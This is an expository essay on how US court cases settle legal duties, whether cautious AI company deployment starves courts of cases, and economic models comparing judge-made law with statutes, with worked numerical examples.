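# Cautious AI deployment and the development of case law

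## How court cases settle legal duties, and how caution could slow them

Case law is the body of rules that courts build up through their decisions, as distinct from statutes, which legislatures pass. In the United States, it supplies most of the rules about who must pay when one person injures another. Judges can rule only on the issues raised by the lawsuits people bring. For a new technology such as artificial intelligence (AI), the rules therefore depend on which disputes arise, who sues, and how many suits last long enough for a judge to rule.

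Two claims about AI build on this point. The first is that careful AI companies prevent the court cases that would establish what the law requires of them, because refusing risky requests, holding back features, buying licences or settling suits gives courts less to rule on. The second is that litigation has settled the law of new technologies better than legislation has. The first claim matters much less if courts are bad at settling such questions.

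### From a complaint to a binding rule

A civil lawsuit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint describing the harm and asking for money or a court order. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. A guide from the ACLU, a civil liberties group, explains that this motion argues the defendant should win now even if the judge believes everything in the complaint. The ruling therefore settles a legal question on assumed facts. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts that a federal judge refused that year to dismiss a suit against Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, by the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide. The ruling let her try to prove her case, but the judge had not yet heard any evidence on whether the chatbot caused the death.

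Discovery comes next, in which the two sides exchange documents and take sworn testimony. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that no important fact is in dispute and the law favours that side. If the judge refuses, a jury (or the judge alone) hears the evidence and decides who is responsible and for how much. A verdict settles only that dispute. It doesn't bind other courts, so a jury in the next county can hear similar evidence and decide the opposite. Verdicts aren't law, but they have some influence because lawyers watch them closely when pricing similar claims.

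The trial judge's legal rulings do not bind other courts either. The law firm Robins Kaplan's *Because Someone Said So, That’s Why* (2015) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that a district court decision "binds no judge in any other case", apart from rules that stop the same parties from relitigating the same dispute. Other judges may still find the opinion convincing.

Binding precedent, a decision that later courts must follow, starts on appeal. The federal courts of appeals cover regional circuits, and each binds only the district courts in its own circuit (Wayne, *Which Court Is Binding?*, 2025). A trial judge in Ohio, for example, must follow the Sixth Circuit and the Supreme Court but is free to disagree with the Ninth Circuit. A disagreement between circuits is called a circuit split. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) lists 97 splits that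 arose or deepened in 2025 and remained unresolved in July 2026. Only the Supreme Court or Congress can resolve a split nationwide, and the Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term.

In injury cases, courts may never reach a single national ruling on a question such as what care a chatbot company owes its users, because negligence and product liability are mostly state law. Each state's highest court has the last word on its own law, and federal appeals rulings do not bind state courts. Copyright is federal law, so one ruling could settle a copyright question nationwide.

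Few suits reach trial. In the year to September 2025, 407,379 federal civil cases ended and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The recent figure exaggerates the drop because 162,125 of the cases belong to one category of personal injury suit that almost never reaches trial. Without them, the share is still only about 0.6%.

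But a case can end in a ruling without a trial. George and Yoon, in *The Visible Trial*, studied about 10 million federal civil cases from 1980 to 2019 and found that about 2% ended in trial and 21% in a recorded settlement, while more than 60% ended in a dismissal or a judgment. They conclude that judges decide far more than the trial rate suggests. That is right, but the 60% figure overstates how many cases end in rulings that could make law. It includes about 919,000 voluntary dismissals, some of which may be private deals, and 570,000 default judgments, where the defendant typically did nothing. Rulings on pretrial motions, which are the most likely to contain legal reasoning that others can use, ended 13.6% of cases.

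Appeals matter more for precedent. In the same data, litigants appealed about 30% of trial outcomes and 22% of granted pretrial motions, but only 1.4% of settlements. A settlement ends a suit by agreement, usually without a ruling and often on confidential terms, so it doesn't resolve the legal question for anyone else. Most appeals also set no precedent, since 85.9% of the appeals courts' opinions and orders on the merits in the year to September 2025 were unpublished, according to U.S. Courts' *Type of Opinion or Order Filed in Cases Terminated on the Merits*. The courts published the other 3,420 opinions, which covered all subjects in federal law.

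### The duties in question

*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI disputes in US federal court opinions, found that plaintiffs rely on statutes that predate AI and that the typical case is between two companies, over intellectual property or consumer protection.

Negligence is the main legal tool for injuries. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people), breached it, could have foreseen the harm, and caused real damage. To decide how much care is reasonable, judges often use reasoning like the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution that costs B is negligent when B < P × L, where P is the probability of the loss it would prevent and L is the size of that loss. Suppose an age check costs $200,000 and removes a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million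 injury. The expected saving is $500,000, so a company that skips the check is negligent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected saving is only $50,000, so skipping the check is not negligent.

Nobody knows P, the probability of harm, for a new AI system. The jury's task is harder still because it must judge P as of the time the company acted. Liz Och, a Denver litigator interviewed in Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider*, imagines jurors in 2030 trying to work out what was foreseeable in 2026.

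Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm from a defective product. It is often strict, meaning that the injured person need not prove carelessness. Litigants dispute whether a chatbot is a "product" at all. Fair use is the US copyright rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, call its application to AI training the central issue in dozens of pending suits. Judges weigh four factors, with no formula for combining them: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

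### How caution could keep cases away

The claim is that doubt about the law makes firms cautious, and cautious firms get into fewer disputes, so fewer disputes end in rulings. Without rulings, both the doubt and the caution persist.

The best illustration of the first link comes from health care. In *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that companies considering AI tools there face so much uncertainty about liability that it may be rational for them to stay away until the rules are clearer. The essay argues from incentives and doesn't count the companies that stayed away. It also gives a counterexample, since AI developers kept training their models on copyrighted text through years of legal doubt. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which deals with AI tools for legal help, gives reasons to expect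 both reactions. Uncertain liability can scare firms off useful experiments, but a firm with few assets has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it could ever pay, so a start-up may carry on regardless. If that is right, uncertainty should most deter large firms with a lot to lose, except where the potential gain is large enough to justify the risk.

The later links in this chain are weaker than they look, because one case can be enough to settle a duty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that a single ruling can turn a speculative theory of liability into the minimum duty for a whole industry. The main concern is therefore whether case supply, the number of disputes on a question that reach a court ruling, falls to zero. A drop from a thousand cases to a hundred may slow the law very little.

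Caution might also shape the law through industry custom, which courts often use as a benchmark for liability. *Spreading the Risk* cites the legal scholars Parchomovsky and Stein, who call this an "anti-innovation bias". If every company withholds a feature, withholding it becomes the custom, and the first company to release it looks careless.

A possible case can drop out at four points:

1. The company never releases the feature.
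2. The company releases it, and it harms no one.
3. It harms someone, who does not sue.
4. The injured person sues, and the suit ends without a ruling on the question.

Safeguards are measures a company uses to limit what its AI system does or who may use it. They can prevent a court case only by keeping a feature unreleased or by preventing harm. Safeguards exist to prevent harm, so anyone who counts a prevented injury as a loss to case law has to explain why the ruling would have been worth the injury. Unreleased features are harder to judge because nobody finds out whether they would have hurt a few people and helped a great many.

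People who suffer harm may fail to sue for reasons that have little to do with safeguards. They may not know that an AI system was involved, their claim may be too small to cover a lawyer's fees, or the terms of service may limit what they can recover. *Visible to the Court* found that several kinds of harm that appear in lists of AI incidents rarely appear in federal opinions. This is consistent with injured people not suing, though suits that settle early or stay in state court would leave the same gap. Licences, which may be cautious but are not safeguards, also prevent suits, since a publisher with a paid deal has no reason to go to court.

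*Visible to the Court* reports that judges often disposed of claims on standing (whether the plaintiff has a concrete injury of the right kind) or because the parties had agreed to private arbitration, before anyone litigated the harm itself. Settlements also end suits early. The law professor James Grimmelmann observed in The Law Reporters' *Anthropic’s Surprise Settlement With US Authors Reshapes AI Copyright Fight* that when the AI company Anthropic settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion, it removed an early chance for a federal appeals court to set binding precedent. In the model in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025), plaintiffs may settle in order to keep the law unclear. But settlements are not evidence that safeguards deprive courts of cases, because by the time a suit settles, someone has already released the product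 and someone else has already sued.

### What "better than legislation" would mean

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim about litigation. It argues that technological breakthroughs provoke wonder, then fear, then statutes that protect established firms and replace durable principles with brittle special rules. It also argues that negligence and product liability already cover self-driving cars and automated medical equipment. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is more guarded. He offers a qualified defence of negligence and expects tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to govern frontier AI mainly because there is so little regulation in advance.

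The objections come from people of quite different politics. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that many AI claims will never reach a court because developers will pull products or settle, and that precedent will come late and from an unrepresentative set of cases. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, like that case law adapts step by step, but concede that it is slow and expensive and leaves a patchwork of rules.

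Much of the debate over whether court-made rules are better than statutes consists of people talking past one another, because "better" can mean several things. Four criteria can be used to compare the two.

The speed at which courts settle a legal duty can be measured in years from the first dispute to a nationally binding rule. The median federal civil trial in the year to September 2025 began 34.8 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials*, and appeals add more time. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026, Wilf-Townsend notes, the docket had more than 1,300 entries and no end in sight in the trial court. He adds that delay can influence the ruling, because the more an industry invests on the assumption that a practice is legal, the harder it becomes for a judge to rule otherwise.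 The count for a statute should run from the same first dispute to the date the statute takes effect. No single court can bind the nation on state-law duties, so a fair substitute for the endpoint is the year by which most states' highest courts agree.

It is easy to check whether a rule lasted, but a bad rule can last too. The Congressional Research Service cites one study that found 65 occasions between 1990 and 1998 when Congress passed a law to overrule or codify an appeals court decision, and another that found 104 overrides of Supreme Court decisions over roughly the same period, although the appeals courts decide vastly more cases. Appeals rulings are harder for Congress to keep track of, so some bad ones probably survive because no legislator noticed them.

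When a court settles a legal duty, the parties pay for the litigation, including the person whose injury made the case possible, whereas taxpayers and the firms that must comply pay for a statute. A concern raised in AI Frontiers is that a mass of state AI laws would weigh most on small companies without compliance teams.

If the parties settle, a court may never answer the legal question their case raised. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes a suit that the parties agreed to settle, leaving open whether the constitutional right to free speech protects AI outputs. Statutes also leave questions for courts to answer, such as what counts as reasonable when a law requires "reasonable protections."

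### What the evidence can show

No known study measures the whole cycle, in which legal doubt leads to caution, caution leads to fewer court cases, and the lack of cases prolongs the doubt. Measuring it would be hard because someone would have to count disputes that never happened. The existing evidence covers separate steps in the cycle.

Economic models can show that the chain from caution to slower case law is coherent and under what conditions it holds, but not how large the effect is. In the model in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018), the law settles because people lose the incentive to make legally controversial choices. Few cases could therefore mean either that the rule has become clear or that firms have become more cautious, and the two look the same from outside.

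In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed a single doctrine, which limits suits over purely financial loss, through 465 state appeals decisions in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The law never settled, and it developed differently in different states. A good supply of cases therefore does not guarantee a settled rule, which complicates both the claim that court cases settle legal duties and the claim that caution could slow that process. Statistics on court decisions also leave out disputes that never reached a court.

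Firms' conduct, such as withholding a feature or buying a licence, shows caution directly but seldom shows the motive, since a company may hold something back because it works badly, costs too much or would embarrass it. The record of AI lawsuits is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is also the newest and contains only the cases that somebody filed. Histories of the internet, software and biotechnology follow a legal question from first dispute to final rule, so they are the only evidence to which all four yardsticks can be applied. There are only a few such histories, though, and nobody can test how the internet would have developed under a different Congress. A researcher could come closest to testing the whole chain by following one AI product sold at the same time in several states or countries, some with clear liability rules and others with unclear ones, and tracking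 what the company withheld, who sued and what the courts decided in each.

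## Economic models of caution and the supply of cases

### Why doubt can produce too much care or too little

The standard economic account of liability once assumed that everybody knows what the law requires. On that assumption, firms take the right amount of care if courts demand it, because a firm that takes less has to pay for the harm it causes and a firm that takes more spends money for nothing. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, dropped the assumption. Under a standard like "reasonable", a firm has to choose its conduct before it knows what a court will require, and this uncertainty can lead it to take too much care or too little. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, summarise the result: people over-comply to lower their chance of a penalty, but when uncertainty is high the threat of a penalty deters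 them less and they under-comply.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, had set out the algebra in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to the fields beside the track. Let x be the amount of risk the railroad creates, B(x) its gain from creating that risk (more trains, cheaper spark guards) and L(x) the expected loss to the farmers. The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would add as much to the farmers' losses as to the railroad's gains. The railroad doesn't know where the court will set the limit, so F(x) stands for the chance that the limit turns out to lie below x. In that event the railroad pays the whole loss. It therefore expects to earn B(x) − F(x)L(x). Starting from x*, a little more risk changes that figure at the rate

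[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where the prime marks a rate of change. If the result is positive, the railroad gains by running more risk than it should, and if it is negative, the railroad gains by running less. The part before the minus sign reflects the chance of escaping liability, in which case the farmers bear the extra loss. The part after it reflects the danger that a little more risk tips the railroad into liability for all the damage, including damage that a careful railroad would also have caused.

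A hypothetical example shows the same trade-off. A firm can take no care, standard care or extra care, and its expected cost is what it spends on care plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Expected harm | Bill if the rule is clear | Bill under moderate doubt | Bill under great doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Standard | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 54 |
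| Extra | 50 | 35 | 50 | 53.5 | 60.5 |

Standard care is best for society, because care and harm together cost 80, against 100 with no care and 85 with extra care. If the law clearly requires standard care, the firm takes it. Under moderate doubt, the firm puts its chance of being held liable at 100% with no care, 50% with standard care and 10% with extra care. Going from standard to extra care costs 10 and prevents only 5 of harm, but it cuts expected damages from 20 to 3.5, so the firm takes more care than is best for society. Under great doubt, the chances for the same three levels of care are 40%, 35% and 30%. Care hardly changes the odds, so the firm does best by taking none.

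In a case that Calfee and Craswell work through, excess care is quite likely even though the court is as likely to set the limit too high as too low. The incentive to take excess care grows with the harm that remains when a firm does everything right. This plausibly applies to a chatbot with a very large number of users, since some will come to harm however well the company designs it. Too little care is most likely where the right precautions would remove almost all the risk.

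The result also depends on how much a losing firm must pay. If it owes only the harm that better care would have prevented, then in Calfee and Craswell's model doubt never produces excess care. In the table, a firm that took standard care when the court wanted extra care would owe 5 instead of 40. Its bill under moderate doubt would be 42.5, so it would have no reason to spend 50 on extra care. But when precautions only lower the odds of an accident, nobody can tell which accidents they would have prevented, and courts sometimes make a careless defendant pay for every accident.

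The firms in this model care only about the average outcome. Calfee and Craswell show that risk-averse firms, which would pay to avoid a gamble, are more prone to excess care. Legal uncertainty can also hurt firms that are not risk-averse. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, say this harm is why large, well-advised companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) links the harm to targeted enforcement, in which the authorities are more likely to pursue a firm the further it strays from what the law requires.

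Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci defend some vagueness in legal standards. Firms with very different costs bunch at the same level of care under a clear and uniform standard, whereas a vague one leads those that can take care cheaply to take more of it. So even if case law settled every legal question about AI, some of the caution that firms gave up as a result might have been worth keeping.

### How the law can settle too early

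These models take the uncertainty as given. Calfee and Craswell wrote in 1985 that models of how precedent evolves had the opposite gap, because they ignored how unclear rules change the conduct that later produces cases. Parameswaran's model combines the two. A court sits for a long time and does not know how much harm an activity does. Identical firms arrive one after another, and each decides how far to push the activity, such as how much smoke to emit next to a neighbour. A firm must compensate the neighbour if the harm exceeds the activity's benefit. The court learns about the harm only from the cases it hears, since it cannot commission a study, and it cannot announce a rule on its own initiative.

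Past rulings establish that some conduct is clearly reasonable and some is clearly unreasonable, but they leave the conduct in between unsettled. Suppose an activity is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, where levels up to 30 are clearly lawful and levels above 80 are clearly unlawful. A firm earns an extra 16 by going from 30 to 55. It sees an even chance that a court would find this unreasonable and award damages of 18, an expected cost of 9, so it goes ahead. A neighbour sues, and the judge examines the evidence and finds that 55 is reasonable, which makes everything up to 55 clearly lawful.

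The next firm can go to 55 with no legal risk. Going to 60 would earn it about 2.5 more. The limit may lie anywhere between 55 and 80, so there is a one-in-five chance that 60 is over it. If it is, the firm owes compensation for all its smoke, say 20, and not just for the last few steps. The expected compensation is 4, which is more than the firm would gain, so it stays at 55. Every later firm does the same, and no more cases arise. If the ideal limit is 75, firms will permanently stay below it, and the court will never see evidence of the mistake.

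In Parameswaran's model, the law settles in this way while some doubt remains, and it may settle on an inefficient rule. A quiet area of law may therefore be one where everybody has stopped testing a rule that is too strict. Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that courts see only a small sample of potential disputes, as Depoorter and Rubin note in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*. The sample is also biased, since it depends on the rules already in force.

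The court in the model can also choose how much to decide at once. A narrow ruling covers only conduct whose proper treatment is clear from the evidence. A broad ruling also covers other conduct, and may treat some of it wrongly. In the example, the judge who learned that 55 is reasonable could have cleared everything up to 70. If the ideal limit is 60, that ruling would wrongly permit conduct between 60 and 70. Parameswaran illustrates the two approaches with Supreme Court opinions. In 2010, Justice Kennedy warned against drawing far-reaching rules from the facts of one case. Justice Breyer, dissenting in 2004, complained that deciding a sentencing question piecemeal would leave tens of thousands of prosecutions in doubt.

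A court that expects more cases has more reason to wait before ruling broadly, because later judges will know more. Where firms are cautious, courts can expect fewer cases, so a judge who does get one has more reason to rule broadly on thin evidence. Caution could therefore make the law on AI cruder as well as slower to develop. The law professor James Gibson has described a different feedback loop in copyright, in which licences bought out of caution come to define what the law requires.

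### A feature nobody wants to release first

Parameswaran's firms differ only in when they arrive. A simpler example, with many firms deciding at the same time, shows why they might all wait. Suppose a new AI feature is worth 10 to a firm, and there is an even chance that a court would hold the firm liable for the harm it does. Damages and legal fees come to 14 if the firm is liable, and its defence costs 2 if it is not. The expected cost is 8, so a risk-neutral firm expects a profit of 2 and releases the feature. A firm that would pay 3 to avoid the risk treats the cost as 11 and withholds the feature. If every firm is this risk-averse, the feature harms no one, no one sues, and no court rules on liability.

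If there are 20 such firms, a ruling of no liability would be worth 10 to each of them, or 200 in total. But the firm that goes first pays the whole cost of finding out. If it wins, it earns 8 after legal fees, and the other 19 can release the feature without a legal fight. If it loses, it is down 4, and the others learn to stay away at no cost. Each firm would like a precedent but would prefer that another firm obtain it, because the precedent is what economists call a public good, a benefit that others share whether or not they helped to pay for it.

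The first firm values the gamble at only 1 less than staying put, so 19 contributions of 0.06 would be enough to change its mind. A trade association could collect that much if its members didn't each hope to benefit without contributing.

The deadlock is also fragile, because a single risk-neutral firm breaks it. If each of the 20 firms independently has a one-in-ten chance of being risk-neutral, the chance that all 20 hold back is only about 12%. The true figure is probably higher, since firms in one industry take advice from the same lawyers and read the same news. Deadlock can also occur without risk aversion, because once the chance of liability rises above two-thirds, the expected cost exceeds 10 and risk-neutral firms withhold too.

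The total of 200 counts only the firms' gains. A ruling of no liability leaves the harm unchanged and uncompensated. Suppose 12 of the 14 is compensation equal to the harm from one release. Twenty releases then cause 240 of harm and gain the firms 200, so the firms' caution was good for everybody else. The total also omits what users gain beyond the price they pay. If that exceeds 2 per release, the public would be better off with the feature on the market. The firms' willingness to pay for a ruling can't show whether it does.

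### Who chooses the disputes that courts decide

Suppose a firm does release the feature and somebody is hurt. The two sides now decide between them whether a judge will rule. In the basic model of settlement, they go to trial only when no sum of money would leave both better off than a trial would. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, write the condition as

Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

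where Pp is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, Pd is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, J is the amount at stake, and C and S are the two sides' combined costs of trying and of settling the case. If a trial would cost 30 more than a settlement and the stake is 100, the parties' estimates have to differ by more than 30 percentage points before they go to court.

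George Priest and Benjamin Klein built on this condition in 1984 to predict that close cases go to trial while clear ones settle. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with a car crash on a road with a limit of 30 miles per hour. Each side estimates the driver's speed and is usually wrong by no more than 5 miles per hour. If the car was doing 50, the driver's side may estimate 45 and the victim's side 55, but both know that the driver was speeding, so they settle. If the car was doing 30, the driver's side may estimate 25 and the victim's side 35, so each expects to win and the case goes to trial.

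Tried cases are therefore not a random sample of disputes, and Klerman and Lee report that most of the evidence supports this. In one study, in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files, 10% of the claims that involved a medical error ended in trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. An exception is a study of New York City injury cases, which found little or no difference in value between settled and tried claims. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, has performed poorly. They thought that about 99% of cases settled, but a better estimate for the United States is two-thirds.

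The Priest and Klein model gives a reason to doubt that legal uncertainty deprives courts of cases. Depoorter and Rubin point out that, under this model, a dispute is more likely to reach judgment when it is unclear how the standard applies to the practice in question. Uncertainty may therefore reduce the number of disputes while raising the share that end in a ruling. A thousand disputes of which 1% reach a ruling produce ten rulings, as do two hundred of which 5% do. But uncertainty leads to trial only when the two sides disagree about the likely outcome. If both put the plaintiff's chance at one half, the left-hand side of the condition is zero and they settle. So a novel legal question should produce more rulings when both sides are overconfident than when both judge their chances realistically.

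All of this assumes that the parties care only about the current case. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) reviews Rubin's 1977 model, in which some parties also care about future cases. Suppose an inefficient rule will cost a company 100 in future disputes and save a consumer group only 40. A trial would cost each side 10 and has an even chance of overturning the rule. The company expects to gain 40 from a trial (half of 100, less its costs), so it won't settle for less. The group expects to lose 30 (half of 40, plus its costs), so it won't pay more, and they go to court. If the rule would cost the company only 40, the company would accept 10 and the group would pay up to 30, so they would settle. Litigants thus challenge inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, and over time courts should overturn the inefficient ones, even if judges don't care about efficiency.

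Rubin himself concluded in 1998 that models of this kind had failed to show that judge-made law is efficient. William Landes and Richard Posner had objected that a lawsuit can strengthen a bad precedent as well as overturn it. Jack Hirshleifer had objected that the law may come to favour whichever side can organise and pay for litigation. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, had emphasised which parties have an interest in precedent. In a suit between an AI company and one injured user, only the company expects to litigate the same point again, so it will press for a new rule whenever the existing one hurts it, whether or not the existing rule is good. The user's lawyers may have more such clients, which reduces this imbalance a little.

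In Parameswaran and Samuel's model, clearer law usually helps defendants, so plaintiffs have reason to avoid a ruling by settling or abandoning a claim, even when going to court costs nothing. Suppose one of the 20 cautious firms releases the feature after all, and a group that wants it off the market sues. The other 19 hold back while the law is unclear and would still hold back if the group won, but they would all release the feature if it lost. Apart from the outcome of the case itself, then, a ruling can only hurt the group. Regulators can have the same reason to settle, which Parameswaran and Samuel associate with regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. They expect such settlements most when the regulator takes a long view.

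Parameswaran and Samuel predict that a far-sighted defendant will create a test case to force a ruling that the plaintiffs would prefer to avoid. Suppose a firm expects to sell an AI feature for five years and would get a ruling at the end of the first. If it wins, it earns 8 in the first year and 10 in each of the next four, for a total of 48. If the ruling goes against it, it loses 4 and withdraws the feature. With equal odds, the average is 22, and even a fairly timid firm should take that bet. Parameswaran's earlier model excludes this behavior because it assumes that firms last for one period or ignore the future. Applied to a large AI company that expects years of sales, that assumption makes the law look more likely to stop developing than it is. Still, some large defendants pay to avoid rulings, as Tesla has done in a number of crash suits.

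*Litigation and the Evolution of Legal Remedies* (Fon and Parisi, 2002) offers an alternative to the model in which plaintiffs avoid clarity. Judges differ in how willing they are to extend legal remedies, and plaintiffs consider the judge's leanings when deciding whether to sue. Expansive judges therefore get more of the borderline claims, and the law drifts steadily towards wider remedies. This differs from Parameswaran and Samuel's model largely in that plaintiffs can find a friendly judge. That assumption seems realistic in the United States, where plaintiffs often have some choice of state or district.

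Private information may push the law the other way. Depoorter and Rubin describe a model by Keith Hylton in which the better-informed side settles the cases in which it is at fault and litigates the rest. An AI company usually knows far more than an injured user about how its system was tested and what complaints it received. If it settles the suits it deserves to lose, precedents will come mostly from suits in which it was not at fault, and judges will base their view of the industry on its better behaviour.

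Lawyers who bring cases in order to change the law also filter which cases reach the courts. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani 2021) models a court that may bend a good rule to spare one person a hardship. In 2014, for example, a Ninth Circuit panel stretched copyright law to help Cindy Lee Garcia, an actress who had received death threats after a film-maker dubbed over her lines with insults to the prophet Muhammad. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the next year. A lawyer who picks cases strategically tends to pass over those that would produce law she considers bad, and many of those cases would also produce bad law for everybody else. In the model, a strategic litigator with modest influence over which cases go forward improves on random selection, even if her views are extreme. However, an extremist with enough power to wait for the perfect case can leave the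 law worse than it would be without a strategic litigator.

### Motives, insurance and many courts

In the worked example, only the fear of liability holds a firm back. Real companies also worry about bad press, complaints from business customers and whether the feature works. If they withhold the feature for these reasons, a favourable ruling won't bring it to market. Competition can also push a firm towards release. A firm that expects to win customers from slower rivals may value the feature at 12 instead of 10, which is enough to make even the cautious firm release first.

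The example also has no insurance. If an insurer charged 9 to cover all the costs, the cautious firm would have a certain gain of 1. Its dislike of risk would no longer hold it back, so it would release the feature, and any suit that followed could produce a ruling. But losses that depend on a single legal question do not average out across customers as losses from car crashes do. An insurer that covered all 20 firms would collect 180. If every firm were sued before the law became clear, it would pay out 40 if the courts found no liability and 280 if they did. Because it faces the same risk as the firms on a larger scale, it may charge heavily for the cover or exclude it. An insurer that does sell the cover may prefer to settle suits, so the feature could be released without a court ruling on the question.

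Parameswaran's model assumes a single court, and this is its assumption furthest from American law, since state law sets most of the duties in question. If a favourable ruling opened only a tenth of the market, it would be worth 1 to each of the 20 firms instead of 10, and going first would be even less attractive. But a firm that faces many courts can release the feature where the law seems most favourable and learn from the results. Having many courts also makes it harder for the law to settle on one rule, and it never did in the construction disputes that Niblett and colleagues followed.

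## Models and data comparing court-made law with statutes

If cases do arrive and judges rule on them, whether this works better than a statute depends on how good the resulting rules are. Economists who model the question disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about judges, legislators and what changes over time.

### Biased judges and a dog that bites

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) examines whether judges who favour one side can still improve the law. In its model, a dog bites a man and the court must decide whether the owner should have kept it on a leash. The answer depends on how aggressive the dog is (a, from 0 for a golden retriever to 1 for a pit bull) and how crowded the place is (d, from 0 for a forest to 1 for a playground). All combinations are equally likely. A leash is worth its cost when a + d is at least 1, so an ideal rule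 would make the owner liable in exactly those cases.

No judge can announce that rule at the start, because judges consider only the facts a dispute brings up, and the first dispute brings up only the dog's temperament. A judge who dislikes both kinds of mistake equally makes owners liable when a is above 1/2. This gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases, since it excuses the owner of a placid dog on a playground and penalises the owner of a fierce one in an empty wood. Later, somebody sues over a placid dog that bit him on a playground. The judge has to respect the precedent but can distinguish it, which means keeping the old rule and adding a new fact that limits its reach. If she also dislikes both kinds of mistake equally, she makes owners of placid dogs liable where d is above 3/4 and owners of fierce dogs liable where d is above 1/4, which reduces the wrong answers to one case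 in eight.

Suppose instead that the later judge cares only about sparing owners. He excuses every owner of a placid dog, and makes owners of fierce dogs liable only where d is above 1/2. The rule is still wrong in a quarter of cases, but all the mistakes now favour owners. The precedent prevented him from excusing every owner. If the first judge had been an extremist who made every owner liable, the later judge could have distinguished that rule until no owner was liable.

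Gennaioli and Shleifer's main result is that distinguishing precedents improves the law on average, however biased the judges are, provided it takes them little effort. They call this the Cardozo Theorem, after the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another. A judge who favours owners is as likely to undo a precedent that favours victims as the reverse, so the biases cancel out, while each new fact that judges add to the rule makes it more accurate. Some disagreement among judges even helps, because a judge who is content with a precedent has less reason to refine it. But the law becomes fully efficient only if all judges are unbiased, distinguishing takes little effort and the two kinds of mistake harm society equally. They call these conditions implausibly strict.

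The improvement comes entirely from the new facts. When judges simply overrule each other, replacing one threshold for a dog's aggressiveness with another, the law becomes unstable and does not get better. Gennaioli and Shleifer acknowledge that they ignore how disputes come to be litigated or settled. If nobody sues over a dog bite on a playground, the law never takes crowds into account. Likewise, if every chatbot company barred minors, courts would never decide how a user's age changes the company's duties. The gap would do no harm while the ban lasted, but a company considering whether to admit minors would have no rulings to guide it.

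### Two meanings of change

*Case Law versus Statute Law* (Ponzetto and Fernandez, 2008) models judges who have differing preferences and are partly bound by precedent. In the model, case law becomes more efficient and predictable over time, but statutes do not. Courts are therefore the better source of law as long as the best rule stays the same, even if the legislature represents the public better than any individual judge does. When society changes, the ideal system uses both courts and legislation.

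In a simplified example, possible rules lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best rule is at 60. Half the judges prefer 40 and half prefer 80, and each ruling moves the law a quarter of the way towards that judge's preference. If the law starts at 20, it reaches 56 on average after eight rulings. In the long run it varies around 60, typically by 7 or 8 points. A statute passed by a legislature that prefers 75 stays at 75. If society then changes so that the best rule is 20, and the judges' views shift to match, the courts need about eight more rulings to get close, whereas a legislature could get there in one vote.

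How fast the courts get there depends on the number of rulings. Eight rulings may take eight years or eighty, so in this model a shortage of cases directly delays progress. Strong precedent also slows the courts. Judges who moved the law only a tenth of the way each time would have reached 43 after eight rulings, though the law would fluctuate less in the long run. Anderlini, Felli and Riboni (2008), in *Statute Law or Case Law?*, point out this trade-off in Ponzetto and Fernandez's model and offer a rival model.

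In the rival model, legislators write one rule for every case and never revise it. Courts can fit each ruling to the facts, but they rule after the event, which creates a temptation. Anderlini and colleagues give patents as one example. Before an invention exists, the prospect of a strong patent encourages research. Once somebody has paid for the research, the public gains if everybody can copy the invention, so a well-meaning court is inclined to side with the copier. For inventions that took hardly any research, siding with the copier is right whether judged before or after the invention.

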